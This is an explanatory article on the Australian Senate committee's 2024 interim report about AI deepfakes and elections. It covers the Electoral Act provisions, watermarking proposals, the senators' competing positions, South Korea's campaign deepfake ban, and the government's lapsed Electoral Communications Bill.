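# The Australian Senate's 2024 interim report on AI and democracy

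## The inquiry, the law it examined and its five recommendations

In October 2024 a committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, published an interim report on the risks that artificial intelligence poses to elections. The committee thought people would almost certainly use AI to spread disinformation at the next federal election, which Australia held on 3 May 2025. But it advised the government to rely on voluntary codes for that election and to take longer over any law against political deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not.

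### The committee and its timetable

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The motion came from Senators Ayers, Shoebridge and David Pocock, according to SmartCompany. The opposition had wanted an inquiry too: James McGrath, in *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence*, reported that Labor and the Greens had voted down his own motion for a joint committee of both houses. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for the Senate inquiry run from industry policy to environmental costs. Only one item of the seven, "potential threats to democracy and trust in institutions from generative AI", concerns elections. (Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images, sound or video on request.)

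Six senators sat on the committee, and no party had a majority. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin, also of Labor, replaced Fatima Payman on 4 July 2024. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds were from the opposition Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties. David Pocock was an independent.

The committee was due to report by 19 September 2024. Two days before that deadline, the Senate extended it to 26 November so that the committee could consider the United States election of 5 November. Muscat (2024), in *Australian AI inquiry delayed by US election*, linked the delay to Sheldon's concern about deepfake political material. The delay left less time before the Australian election due in 2025, so the committee reported on democracy first and promised to update those findings in its final report.

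The interim report appeared on 10 October 2024 and the final report on 26 November 2024, according to the Senate's official record, the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committees administered by the Senate Committee Office*. The final report's opening chapter, the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, misprints the interim report's date as 10 October 2023, five months before the committee existed. The committee had held all six of its public hearings by October 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. The inquiry received 245 public submissions in all. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026.

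### What witnesses feared, and what they hoped for

Much of the evidence about harm concerned the low cost of making deceptive content with AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on Democracy*, the main chapter of the interim report, reports a warning from the Department of Home Affairs that malicious actors could now produce large volumes of convincing false articles, posts, audio and video quickly and cheaply. Foreign governments could do so in several languages at once. A deepfake needs only a few source images. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties added that AI can generate fake accounts in bulk, which make a person or policy look more popular than it is.

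Australians can vote well before polling day. Andrew Ray, whose 2021 law journal article the committee drew on, pointed out that a deepfake released during early voting or on the eve of the poll leaves its target almost no time to reply before people vote. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security in Britain had sorted the threats by phase: attacks on candidates' reputations early in the campaign, confusion about the voting process near polling day, and allegations of fraud after the polls close.

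The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the national broadcaster, raised the concern that once voters know any recording might be fake, a politician can dismiss a damaging but genuine one as fake. This harm, known as the "liar's dividend", can occur without anyone making a deepfake. It grows with public awareness of deepfakes, so warning the public about them can make it worse.

Deakin Law School and others described a different kind of harm. Clare McGlynn, a legal expert on online abuse, has said that people use pornographic deepfakes to harass women politicians and make them seem less serious. Such a video may never mention an election, so electoral law is poorly suited to dealing with it. Parliament had already addressed part of this problem in August 2024, when it passed a bill strengthening the criminal offences for sharing sexual deepfakes without consent.

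The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), the independent body that runs federal elections, supplied a list of cases from abroad, all from 2024:

- In the United States, a robocall that reportedly used a cloned voice of President Biden urged voters to skip the New Hampshire primary.
- In Pakistan, the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan claimed victory for his party in an AI-made video.
- In India, an AI-generated video showed M. Karunanidhi, a dead former chief minister of Tamil Nadu, praising his son, who held the same office.
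- In Indonesia, a deepfake of the dead president Suharto endorsed his old party.
- In South Korea, the election authority reportedly detected 388 items that broke a new ban on campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a poll.

The committee added others, including a fake audio clip from Slovakia's 2023 campaign in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote.

The AEC's named examples are mixed. Khan was using AI to speak for himself from prison, and Suharto's endorsement could not have fooled anyone who knew he was dead. Only the New Hampshire call was meant to stop people voting, and none of the examples comes with evidence that it changed a result. The committee forecast attempts at disinformation as "a near certainty" but did not say whether they would work. In its final report, three weeks after the American vote, it noted that AI appeared not to have had a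 significant impact there, but it again endorsed its interim recommendations.

Witnesses also saw uses for the technology. Three researchers at RMIT University argued that AI could help voters understand legislation and policy proposals. The committee cited United Nations material on chatbots that tell people where and how to vote, and a European Parliament paper on software that summarises the opinions in an online debate and steers participants away from insults. Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, mentioned that AI could translate campaign messages into other languages. This was one of his reasons for opposing a total ban, which he called "very, very hard to enforce", AAP reported in *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*. He wanted AI-generated election material to be labelled instead.

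### Two sections of the Electoral Act

Rogers told the committee that the AEC had neither the legal powers nor the technical means to deal with AI-generated falsehoods about voting. His point about legal powers rests on two provisions of the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), cited here as in force on 31 March 2026.

Section 321D is about authorisation, meaning a statement of who is responsible for a piece of electoral matter. Electoral matter is material that someone communicates mainly to influence how people vote in a federal election. The duty to authorise it arises in three situations:

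1. Someone has paid for all or part of the making or distribution of an electoral advertisement.
2. The matter appears on one of a list of items, such as a leaflet, poster, sticker or how-to-vote card.
3. The matter comes from, or on behalf of, a "disclosure entity". Parties, candidates, sitting members of Parliament and registered campaign groups all fall into this class.

An online advertisement from a party must carry the party's name, its town or city, and the name of the person responsible. Printed items need a full address. If these details are missing or wrong, the responsible person or body faces a civil penalty of up to 120 penalty units (a unit is a sum fixed by federal law). The duty under section 321D applies all year round, whether or not the content is true. Outside the first situation, it does not cover communications for personal purposes. One stated aim of this part of the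 Act is to leave voters free to talk to each other about elections.

Section 329 prohibits deception only within narrow limits. During the election period, from the issue of the writs (the formal orders for an election) to the close of polling, nobody may publish or distribute material that is likely to mislead an elector "in relation to the casting of a vote". This includes publishing on the internet. An individual who breaks the rule faces up to three years in prison, 100 penalty units or both. Someone who did not know the material was misleading, and could not reasonably have known, has a defence.

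The section's scope depends on the meaning of "casting", which the High Court settled in 1981 in *Evans v Crichton-Browne*. Maley explains in *Managing electoral disinformation*, a chapter of a 2026 book on the 2025 election, that the section applies only to the process by which people carry out their voting decision, not to matter that misleads them while they are deciding whom to vote for. The Federal Court found such a breach over signs at polling places in the Melbourne electorates of Chisholm and Kooyong in 2019. The signs were in Chinese script, used colours like the AEC's, and misled voters about how to cast their votes.

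### One fake video, three outcomes

Suppose that a week before polling day, a deepfake appears online in which the prime minister announces a new tax on family homes, though no such policy exists.

In the first version, a rival party pays to run the video as an advertisement with the correct authorisation on screen, so the party has complied with section 321D. Section 329 does not apply either, because the lie is about what the prime minister would do in office and so affects the choice of candidate. The AEC therefore has no power to act. The prime minister has to go to court, for instance for an injunction or under defamation law, or ask the platform to take the video down.

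If the fake video carries no authorisation and is a paid advertisement, or comes from a party or candidate, the person responsible has breached section 321D. The Electoral Commissioner can demand information and documents from anyone who may hold relevant ones, inside or outside Australia, and the AEC can seek an injunction or a civil penalty. Maley lists eight electorates where the AEC acted over badly authorised signs in 2025, and a ninth where it acted over unauthorised leaflets. But the breach is the missing authorisation, so a party could add its details and run the same fake again. Section 321D does not apply at all if the maker is a private citizen with no tie to any campaign who posts the video without paying to promote it. The AEC is then in the same position as with an authorised video. This last case matters most for AI, since the witnesses' main worry was that anyone can now make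 such a video for almost nothing.

In the third version, the fake prime minister tells voters to mark a single box on a ballot paper where they must number every box. That misleads people about the casting of a vote, so section 329 applies whether or not the video carries an authorisation. Whoever published the video risks prosecution, and the AEC can seek an injunction. The AEC can also correct the record and press the platforms to act, as it already does with false claims about the voting process. If the same video had come out a month before the writs were issued, section 329 would not have applied.

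The Act protects the voting process and requires campaigners to identify themselves, but it leaves opponents, journalists and voters to judge whether political claims are true. AI did not create this gap, which would also apply to a forged letter. Even in the third version, though, AI adds a problem of proof and detection. No law required a label on AI-generated electoral matter, and the AEC told the committee that it would depend on others to identify such content.

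### Watermarks, credentials and the constitutional limit

Watermarking and credentialling are two ways of supplying that missing information. A watermark is a signal in an AI system's output that marks it as AI-generated. Any viewer can read a visible watermark, such as a caption or logo across a picture, but anyone with editing software can try to crop it out. An invisible watermark is a pattern, for example in an image's pixel values, that people cannot see but a matching program can detect. It can survive some editing, but it informs people scrolling past only if the platform runs the detector and displays the result.

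Credentialling records a file's history. Adobe described to the committee an open standard called Content Credentials, which lets a creator or publisher attach a record of names, dates and the tools used that stays with the file. A news organisation could use it to show that its footage is genuine, so it partly addresses the liar's dividend as well as deepfakes.

Both methods work best with people who mean no harm. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, supported watermarking but warned that bad actors might create false watermarks. Others can remove marks or use tools that never add them, so a missing mark proves little. To address this, the engineers' association IEEE proposed asking legitimate creators to mark their work, then gradually pressing platforms to demote or exclude whatever fails the check. That would require nearly universal adoption, which the companies had not reached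 in 2024. Amazon called its own watermarking technology "incomplete" and Microsoft was still "actively exploring" the method.

Any compulsory labelling scheme or ban must also respect the implied freedom of political communication. The High Court has read this freedom into the Australian Constitution as a limit on legislation, not a personal right. A law can be invalid if it restricts political speech more than its purpose justifies. Ray advised legislators to keep any rule proportionate and tailored to the specific threat.

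### The five recommendations

The recommendations, which the Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) lists in full, are those of the committee's majority; the six senators split three ways. In substance they are:

1. Ahead of the next federal election, the government should implement voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling of AI-generated content.
2. The government should thoroughly review possible regulation of political and electoral deepfakes, "for legislative response prior to the election of the 49th Parliament". The review should include mandatory codes for AI developers and for publishers, social media platforms among them, and prohibitions on producing or spreading political deepfakes during election periods.
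3. Any law restricting AI-generated political material should complement three other reforms: the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, the bill on misinformation and disinformation then before Parliament, and the planned law on truth in political advertising.
4. The mandatory guardrails, binding duties that the government had proposed in September 2024 for high-risk uses of AI, should also apply to AI systems in electoral or political settings.
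5. The government should examine ways to improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians and government agencies.

Only the first two recommendations have deadlines, and the second deadline is easy to misread. It is the election of the 49th Parliament, due by 2028. The 47th Parliament was sitting when the committee reported, and the May 2025 election produced the 48th. Information Age's *misinformation in federal election a near certainty* read the passage the same way at the time. The majority asked for a review in which a ban was one option, with legislation to follow, rather than for a ban in time for the 2025 election.

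The majority's main reason was that it thought there was probably too little time to design a scheme, consult on it and enact it before the next election. It also had not yet answered some basic questions about a ban, such as how to protect satire and who would enforce the law, given that the AEC did not want to.

In its first recommendation, the majority proposed voluntary codes for 2025 because they could be ready in time, although a few paragraphs earlier it had written that it was "unconvinced" that such codes would produce robust watermarking or credentialling. Rogers had told the committee in May that some electoral authorities overseas ask candidates and parties to sign a code of conduct, and that Australia could do the same without legislation. The first recommendation covers the marking of AI content but includes no code for the parties' own campaigns.

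## The three positions on the committee

Only the two Labor senators, Tony Sheldon and Lisa Darmanin, accepted the interim report without comment. The other four disputed it, and Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*, reported that it lacked the endorsement of most of the committee. It is only formally the majority's report, and Sheldon signed it as chair. David Shoebridge of the Greens and the independent David Pocock wanted a ban on political deepfakes in force before the 2025 election, while James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition thought Sheldon was already too ready to restrict speech.

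### The chair's case for waiting

In the "committee view" published over his name at the end of the main chapter, Sheldon accepted that a ban modelled on South Korea's "could be an effective approach in Australia", but he worried about writing one in the seven months or so before an election. He thought a hurried ban might prohibit parody or a party's honest use of AI to explain a policy, favour one side in practice, or infringe the implied freedom of political communication. He wanted support from across politics first, with proper notice and public education.

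Witnesses had given him reasons for caution. Lucinda Longcroft of Google said that nobody should be able to apply such a law in a partisan way. The Allens Hub, a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, described how India had responded to online misinformation with emergency powers and more censorship. It urged Australia to go slowly and learn from other countries. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted precise definitions and enough openness for citizens to see how officials were applying the law.

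A ban also needs someone to enforce it. Some participants suggested the AEC, but Rogers saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to decide what counts as disinformation. He was willing to deal only with material that misleads people about the act of voting. The AEC runs the count, so a candidate it had ruled against during the campaign would have a reason to distrust the result. Sheldon agreed with Rogers and proposed no other enforcer. He added that a fake could come from a party, a lobby group, a lone Australian or a foreign government, and that it is hard to establish who made it and why.

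His argument about time is weaker than his argument about design. The government had announced its plans for truth in political advertising in July 2022, and Rogers had warned the committee about AI in May 2024, so the shortage of time by October 2024 was partly due to earlier delay. Sheldon blamed the Coalition for holding up the 2022 plans.

### The evidence on voluntary codes

Sheldon recommended voluntary codes despite his doubts about them, which makes sense only if he meant them as a stopgap. He did write that the companies' existing efforts provided "some mitigation" while governments had no mature laws. The evidence in the Parliament of Australia chapter supported both the recommendation and the doubts.

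DIGI, which represents digital platforms, argued that companies could make voluntary commitments quickly and coordinate them across countries. Its main example was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which 25 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed in February 2024. Google said it was committed to watermarking what its AI products generate. It also required election advertisers to disclose AI-generated or digitally altered material prominently, and it had stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions on some election topics. But Google acknowledged that identifying AI content within its products depended on context and on what creators disclosed, rather than on watermarks. Someone who made a fake with another tool and didn't disclose it might therefore escape notice.

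The Tech Council of Australia supported watermarking but did not think it was a "silver bullet". It wanted companies to combine watermarks with other ways of authenticating content, and the public to become better at judging what they see. Some senators were sceptical too. Brookes reported in *Senate doubts 'nutrition labels' can stem flow of AI harm* that they questioned Adobe's representatives about whether the company's content credentials were a meaningful answer to deepfakes.

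Reset.Tech, a digital policy group, objected to the lack of scrutiny. Platforms were deciding minute by minute how to manage the risks of generative AI, and nobody could compel them to "show their workings" to Australian regulators or to change their policies. Reset.Tech wanted comprehensive regulation and, as a quicker step, suggested requiring AI companies to stop their tools from making deepfakes of Australian parliamentary candidates. This would regulate toolmakers rather than speakers, but it would not affect tools outside Australia's reach.

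Several large technology companies signed the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation in 2021. The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, considered the code ineffectual. This was the most relevant evidence on the point because it concerned a voluntary code already operating in Australia, but Sheldon's chapter reports the Centre's judgment without any supporting figures.

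Rogers had offered more options. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024) lists mandatory watermarking of AI-generated electoral content and both mandatory and voluntary codes for technology companies. It names India and Canada as countries with codes of conduct for candidates and parties. The Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University suggested a pledge that would let politicians publicly disclaim any use of AI in their advertising.

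### South Korea's 90-day ban

Sheldon wanted the government to study South Korea's December 2023 law on AI-generated campaign material, and Pocock wanted the government to follow it. From 90 days before an election through election day, the law bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) points out that the ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown has consented, or the item is labelled as a deepfake.

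According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), a Korean parliamentary committee that took up the subject in November 2023 at first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label. Jang Dong-hyeok, a member, then argued that the law could not easily define a fake video and that the scope for abuse was wide. His argument helped move the committee to a blanket ban, which passed the following month. Both sides of the Australian dispute can use this example, since it shows that a parliament can legislate within weeks, but also that legislators in a hurry may settle a problem of definition by banning nearly everything.

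Nearly all of the 388 violations that both the AEC and Sheldon cited were posts that Korean officials asked someone to take down. According to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*, the Korean election commission's running total under the deepfake provision on the day before the April 2024 vote was 387, made up of 384 requests to delete material, two requests to comply with the law and one warning. Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* gives the same total and dates the count from 29 January, so it covers about ten weeks. The commission filed its first complaint against makers or distributors of deepfakes in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. The count is evidence that officials could find fakes and ask for their removal, but it doesn't show how many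 they missed or whether the ones they found would have misled anyone.

Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney told the inquiry that the Korean approach had three elements:

1. Parliament changed the law.
2. The regulator received the resources to enforce it.
3. The regulator could work closely with social media companies to have illegal deepfakes removed quickly.

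Australia had part of the third element, because the AEC, its electoral regulator, already worked with platforms on false claims about voting. But Australia had no equivalent law, and the AEC did not want to enforce one.

Later Korean elections support Santow's emphasis on resources. The commission recorded 10,510 cases in the 2025 presidential election, and by 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, it had requested the deletion of another 8,832 posts. It had set up a 440-member team and was relying on detection software, Korea JoongAng Daily reported, but could not easily see what people shared in closed chat groups. The rise since 2024 may be due to more fakes, more searching or both, but people are still making fakes despite the threat of prison.

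Open Net Korea, which campaigns for free expression online, challenged the ban before the country's Constitutional Court in October 2025. It argued that the law applies to satire, parody and truthful reconstructions of real events, and that an existing offence of publicising false facts already covers the harmful cases. A year earlier, Sheldon had left a similar question about satire open.

### The case for acting before the 2025 election

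Shoebridge (2024), in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, thought the danger justified a quick law, even an imperfect one. He mainly objected that a properly authorised deepfake of the prime minister would be legal at the coming election. He had asked the committee to recommend a ban from the issue of the writs to the day after the election, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, in line with exceptions in the Copyright Act. The ban would then have expired when the new Parliament began. Shoebridge admitted that passing it in time "would be a challenge".

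These limits address much of Sheldon's concern. A badly drafted law does less damage if it exempts satire and lasts for only one campaign, and the next Parliament would have had to legislate again to keep this one.

Shoebridge's wording is less satisfactory. He described his target as "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates". If he meant authorisation under section 321D, the ban would have missed the case he complained about. It would mainly have affected private citizens who post fakes without paying to promote them, since that section already covers campaigners.

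The other reading is that "unauthorised" meant without the consent of the person shown. He probably meant this, because it fits his complaint much better and matches his reference to the Copyright Act, since copyright depends on the owner's permission. But he did not define the word. If his amendment had become a bill, the definition would have decided whether a party could still pay for a fake of its opponent and run it lawfully. The word "videos" leaves another gap, since it does not obviously cover a cloned voice on the telephone, as in the New Hampshire robocall.

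*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* went further, recommending a ban on "any generative AI content" in election material before the 2025 vote. Parliament would then review the ban and work out compulsory disclosure rules before the following election. Pocock was mainly concerned about deepfake videos and voice clones. He also wanted the codes to be mandatory. He acknowledged that fakes were not new, citing the Loch Ness monster photographs of 1934, but wrote that making a convincing one used to take time, skill and money. His best argument was that campaigns would lose little from a temporary ban, since Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while Parliament settled the permanent rules.

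The breadth of Pocock's proposal weakens it. A ban on any generative AI content would cover a leaflet a candidate drafted with a chatbot, or an accurate machine translation of a speech, and he listed no exemptions. He called his approach consistent with South Korea's, but the Korean ban covers only realistic sounds, images and videos. He also named Reset.Tech, Santow and Per Capita as supporters of the Korean model, but their evidence, as quoted in Sheldon's chapter, is less definite. Reset.Tech proposed duties for AI companies, Per Capita asked for "strong restrictions" around elections, and Santow described how the Korean system worked.

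Pocock had already shown his concern in September 2024, when he posted two AI-generated videos to social media. One showed Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in a courtyard at Parliament House, announcing a total ban on gambling advertising, phased in over three years. The other showed the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, pledging the Coalition's support. Neither man had made these statements. Johnson (2024), in *Pocock makes deepfakes of PM and Dutton*, noticed some slightly jarring speech but thought the videos would easily convince many voters. Pocock called them low-budget and warned that someone with worse intentions could do better.

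Barton reported in *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning* that Pocock told viewers the videos were fake and that there were "currently no laws about making videos like that". He was right about electoral law, but the claim was too broad, because a person shown in a deepfake may have remedies in tort or intellectual property law. The videos showed that one senator's office could cheaply make both leaders appear to announce invented policies. They did not test whether voters would believe such videos, because Pocock disclosed that they were fake. Whether a ban would cover them depends on how it is drafted. Shoebridge's exemptions might well have protected them as satire or fair criticism, whereas South Korea's law makes no exception for labelled campaign deepfakes.

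The government was noncommittal. A spokesperson for Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral matters, told Johnson that it was considering the AEC's advice and that AI was "not technology that we can stop".

Pocock disagreed with Sheldon mostly about speed. In further comments under the same title, published with the final report in November 2024, he supported all of the chair's recommendations but wanted some to "go further, faster", and he was still asking for a ban before the election.

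### The Coalition's dissent

McGrath and Reynolds, in their *Dissenting report* (2024), opposed only one of the five recommendations outright. Their answers in October 2024 were:

- Recommendation 1, voluntary codes on marking AI content: no objection in principle, but they reserved their final position until they could assess the American policy response after the United States election.
- Recommendation 2, a review of possible laws on deepfakes: they would welcome the review but would not support a rushed law, especially one that restricted speech.
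- Recommendation 3, fitting any AI law to the government's other reforms: strong opposition.
- Recommendation 4, applying the mandatory guardrails to elections: no objection in principle, with the same reservation as for the first.
- Recommendation 5, better AI literacy: no objection, but the government should consult the Opposition extensively about the design of any education programme.

They opposed the third recommendation because the AI law it proposed was designed to complement two reforms they rejected: the misinformation bill, which they called "dystopian", and laws on truth in political advertising.

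McGrath and Reynolds argued that separating truth from opinion and falsehood is "an inherently subjective process" and that no public body, however independent and qualified, is fit to do it for everyone else. They thought civil society should hold people to account for false statements, and that the state should not prohibit those statements in advance. In their view, an official with the power to declare a claim false could use it against the government's opponents. They therefore warned that a rushed law might be a cure "worse than the disease".

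This is a better argument against a truth in advertising law than against a ban on deepfakes. People can disagree about what a tax policy will cost families, but whether the prime minister said certain words on camera is usually a matter of fact. McGrath and Reynolds did not discuss the difference. Still, a ban that exempts satire and fair criticism would require an official or judge to decide what counts as satire, which is close to the kind of judgment they did not want the government to make.

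After the American election, McGrath and Reynolds addressed the first four recommendations together in a second dissenting report under the same title. They still thought Australia's rules needed review. But they argued that AI had produced little political disinformation in the United States, so it was "unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australia's democracy". In the same report, they also called AI an unprecedented risk to democratic institutions, among other things, and called the government's inaction on AI policy a disgrace. The two judgments are compatible if the risk is large but not imminent, though that makes it harder to accuse the government of delay.

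They also raised a practical objection. Any code or ban needs a definition of AI, and they thought the one in the committee's final report was broad enough to include predictive text and routine image adjustments. If a labelling rule were that broad, campaigners would label everything to be safe, and voters would learn nothing from the labels.

### The four points in dispute

The senators disagreed about how large the threat was, how useful voluntary measures were, who could enforce a law impartially, and whether a ban would be compatible with the implied freedom of political communication.

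The senators disagreed more about how much proof of harm Parliament needed before it acted than about whether people would try to deceive voters with AI. Shoebridge and Pocock were willing to legislate based on examples from abroad. McGrath and Reynolds saw the lack of major AI disruption in the American election as a reason not to hurry. Sheldon was nearly certain that people would try to deceive voters, but he still thought getting the law right mattered more than passing it quickly.

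A voluntary code binds only those who sign up. Google or a major party might join to protect its reputation, but someone running an anonymous account has no reason to. Sheldon thought voluntary codes were worth having for one election, while Pocock wanted compulsory ones. The difficulty of defining AI, which the Coalition raised, applies to both voluntary and compulsory codes.

Neither Shoebridge nor Pocock named an enforcer in his comments. The courts are one possibility. Candidates, like the AEC, can already seek injunctions against breaches of the Electoral Act. Andrew Ray proposed lasting injunctions that would also cover re-uploads of a deepfake, and a power to compel whoever published it to correct the record. Using the courts would spare the AEC from judging content, but courts need time, and there may be very little in the last days of a campaign.

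Shoebridge's exemptions and expiry date would have made his ban easier to defend than Pocock's against a challenge based on the implied freedom of political communication. Sheldon left the constitutional question to the review. McGrath and Reynolds considered free speech more than "a mere constitutional guardrail", so a High Court ruling in favour of a ban might not have satisfied them. Members of the New South Wales Parliament had much the same constitutional argument in 2026 over a state ban on election deepfakes, according to NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*.

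## What the government did with the recommendations

The government introduced a bill against misleading election deepfakes within weeks of the interim report, but never brought it to a vote. Australians voted on 3 May 2025 under the same electoral law the committee had examined. After the election, the government left the question to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters (JSCEM), the parliamentary committee that reviews each federal election.

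### A guide in place of a code

The first recommendation, for voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling, had the tightest deadline: the 2025 election, which turned out to be less than seven months away. The government appears to have missed it. Its formal response, tabled on 1 April 2026, lists the recommendation under two headings but names no code from before the election. If the government had arranged one, it probably would have said so. Voters in 2025 therefore had to rely on companies' existing commitments, such as the Tech Accord and Google's disclosure rule for election advertisers.

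The closest thing to a code in the response is a guide called *Being Clear About AI-Generated Content*. The National AI Centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI, released it in December 2025, seven months after the vote. It advises businesses on how to tell people that content is AI-generated or modified, to increase customers' trust. A political party could also follow this advice, but the government described the guide alongside policy templates and training for small firms, not in the part of the response about elections.

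A guide is also weaker than a voluntary code because companies don't sign it. When companies sign a code, the public knows who has made a commitment and can complain if a signatory breaks it. The main attraction of voluntary codes had been speed, but they seem not to have been ready for the election either.

### The Electoral Communications Bill

The government introduced the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill on 18 November 2024, 39 days after the interim report appeared. This was the long-promised law on truth in political advertising, and it also dealt with deepfakes. The official summary, the Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024), describes two rules for campaigners:

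- Nobody could authorise certain electoral matter that was inaccurate and misleading to a material extent, whether they had made it with AI or with a pair of scissors.
- Electoral matter that someone had created or modified with digital technology would have to carry a statement to that effect.

The ban would have covered only material that purported to be factual, as Brookes reported in *Govt’s election deepfake ban to ‘languish’ until 2026*. The law would have applied only to advertisements and to items such as pamphlets and posters that already needed authorisation. It exempted opinion, satirical, artistic, academic and educational communications, professional news media, and private or parliamentary communications. Shoebridge had proposed a similar list of exceptions a month earlier, and the exception for satire dealt with one of Sheldon's main worries.

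The disclosure rule was less precisely targeted. It covered material "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". The word "substantially" would probably have exempted a photograph that someone had only brightened. But "digital technology" covers much more than AI, so on that wording alone, a party might have had to label any leaflet it designed on a computer. McGrath and Reynolds warned about this kind of over-labelling.

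The bill would also have created an enforcer, which neither the majority nor the senators who wanted a ban had named. This was a 15-member Electoral Communications Panel, led by a retired Federal Court judge. The panel would have made its initial decisions within two days and could have asked whoever authorised the material to change or remove it. If they refused, the panel would have had to go to the Federal Court. The new civil penalties went up to $330,000.

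The panel would have been part of the AEC but independent of it, leaving the commission to concentrate on running elections. This only partly addressed Rogers's fear for the AEC's neutrality, since a candidate who lost a ruling just before polling day might not care much whether it came from the panel or the AEC itself. It would not have satisfied McGrath and Reynolds, who objected to any such body.

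### The fake video under the bill

Under the existing Electoral Act, a rival party can lawfully use an authorised advertisement to run the deepfake of the prime minister announcing a new tax on family homes. If the whole bill had been in force, the party would very likely have broken the ban, because the video presents a fictitious announcement as fact. The panel could have asked the party to withdraw it within two days, and gone to court if the party refused. An on-screen label would have met the disclosure rule, but to avoid the ban, the party would still have had to argue that the label stopped the video from misleading anyone, or that the video was satire.

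Even if Parliament had passed the bill at once, the ban would not have applied at the 2025 election. Brookes reported that it would not start until 2026 and that only the disclosure rule might be ready in time. Under that rule alone, the rival party could have lawfully run its fake prime minister as long as it disclosed the digital alteration. So for that election, the bill offered something close to the labels Rogers had asked for, but not the ban Shoebridge and Pocock wanted.

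The full scheme also had gaps. If the party released the video on the Thursday evening before a Saturday poll, the panel could meet its two-day deadline and still be too late. The bill would also have ended the ban on broadcast election advertising in the last three days of voting. Television and radio stations could then have carried the fake when its target had the least chance to reply.

The bill followed the existing authorisation rules, so it would not have covered a private citizen who made the same video and posted it without paying to promote it. It also did not include the mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms that the committee had asked the government to consider in the second recommendation.

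### How the bill lapsed, and who revived it

The House of Representatives never voted on the bill. The government introduced it and moved the second reading, the stage at which members debate a bill's principles, on the same day. The bill went no further and lapsed on 28 March 2025, when the House was dissolved for the election.

Zali Steggall, an independent member of the House, had predicted in November that the government would let the bill "languish" because, she thought, the government wanted to stay free to lie in its own advertising. Her prediction is better supported than her claim about the motive. In the same week, the government introduced a second bill, the Electoral Reform Bill, on political donations and campaign spending. The Australia Institute's *Electoral Reform Bill analysis* (2025) records that this bill was about 200 pages long and passed the House two days after it was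 introduced, so the government could move quickly on electoral law when it chose to. Government and Coalition members also voted together against a crossbench attempt to send both bills to an inquiry.

A kinder explanation is that the Coalition opposed laws on truth in political advertising, so the government would have needed the Greens and independents to pass this bill in the Senate. But Shoebridge and Pocock were asking for stronger measures, sooner. The government never asked them or the others to vote on the bill, so whether they would have accepted it is unknown.

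The Australia Institute also lists the deadlines the government set itself and missed. The government had announced that it would introduce its electoral reforms before the end of 2023, then in August 2024, then in September, then in October. It introduced them in the last sitting fortnight of the year. Sheldon had argued for waiting partly because he doubted there was time to design a scheme, but the government had a detailed one before Parliament less than six weeks later. The delayed start of the ban suggests that the government agreed with him about the time needed to set up a scheme.

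In his comments on the final report, published eight days after the bill's introduction, Pocock complained that the government had not acted on the second recommendation. He was right that it had not acted on the review the majority had asked for, and its April 2026 response mentions no special review of deepfake laws either. But the bill covered much of the same subject, and Pocock evidently came to see some use in it, because he reintroduced it in the Senate as a private senator's bill on 30 July 2025. The official summary of his version, the Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025), matches the government's summary word for word. The bill is far narrower than the ban on "any generative AI content" that he had proposed for the 2025 election.

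By November 2025, Pocock's bill had not progressed beyond his own motion for a second reading. The labelling rule had not become law by October 2026 either. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reported that Jeff Pope, by then the Electoral Commissioner, was still raising the idea of a legal duty to label deepfakes.

The second recommendation is still open, however, since its deadline is the election due by 2028.

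### The misinformation bill and the mandatory guardrails

By the end of 2025 the government was not pursuing any of the three reforms named in the third recommendation: the truth in political advertising law, the misinformation bill and the mandatory guardrails.

The government gave up the misinformation bill first. The Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024) would have given platforms duties concerning content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to contribute to certain kinds of serious harm. It would also have given the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, stronger powers to enforce those duties. This approach had one advantage over the Electoral Communications Bill, because a platform can act on a post from an anonymous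 account, whereas an authorisation rule is of little use if nobody knows who the author is.

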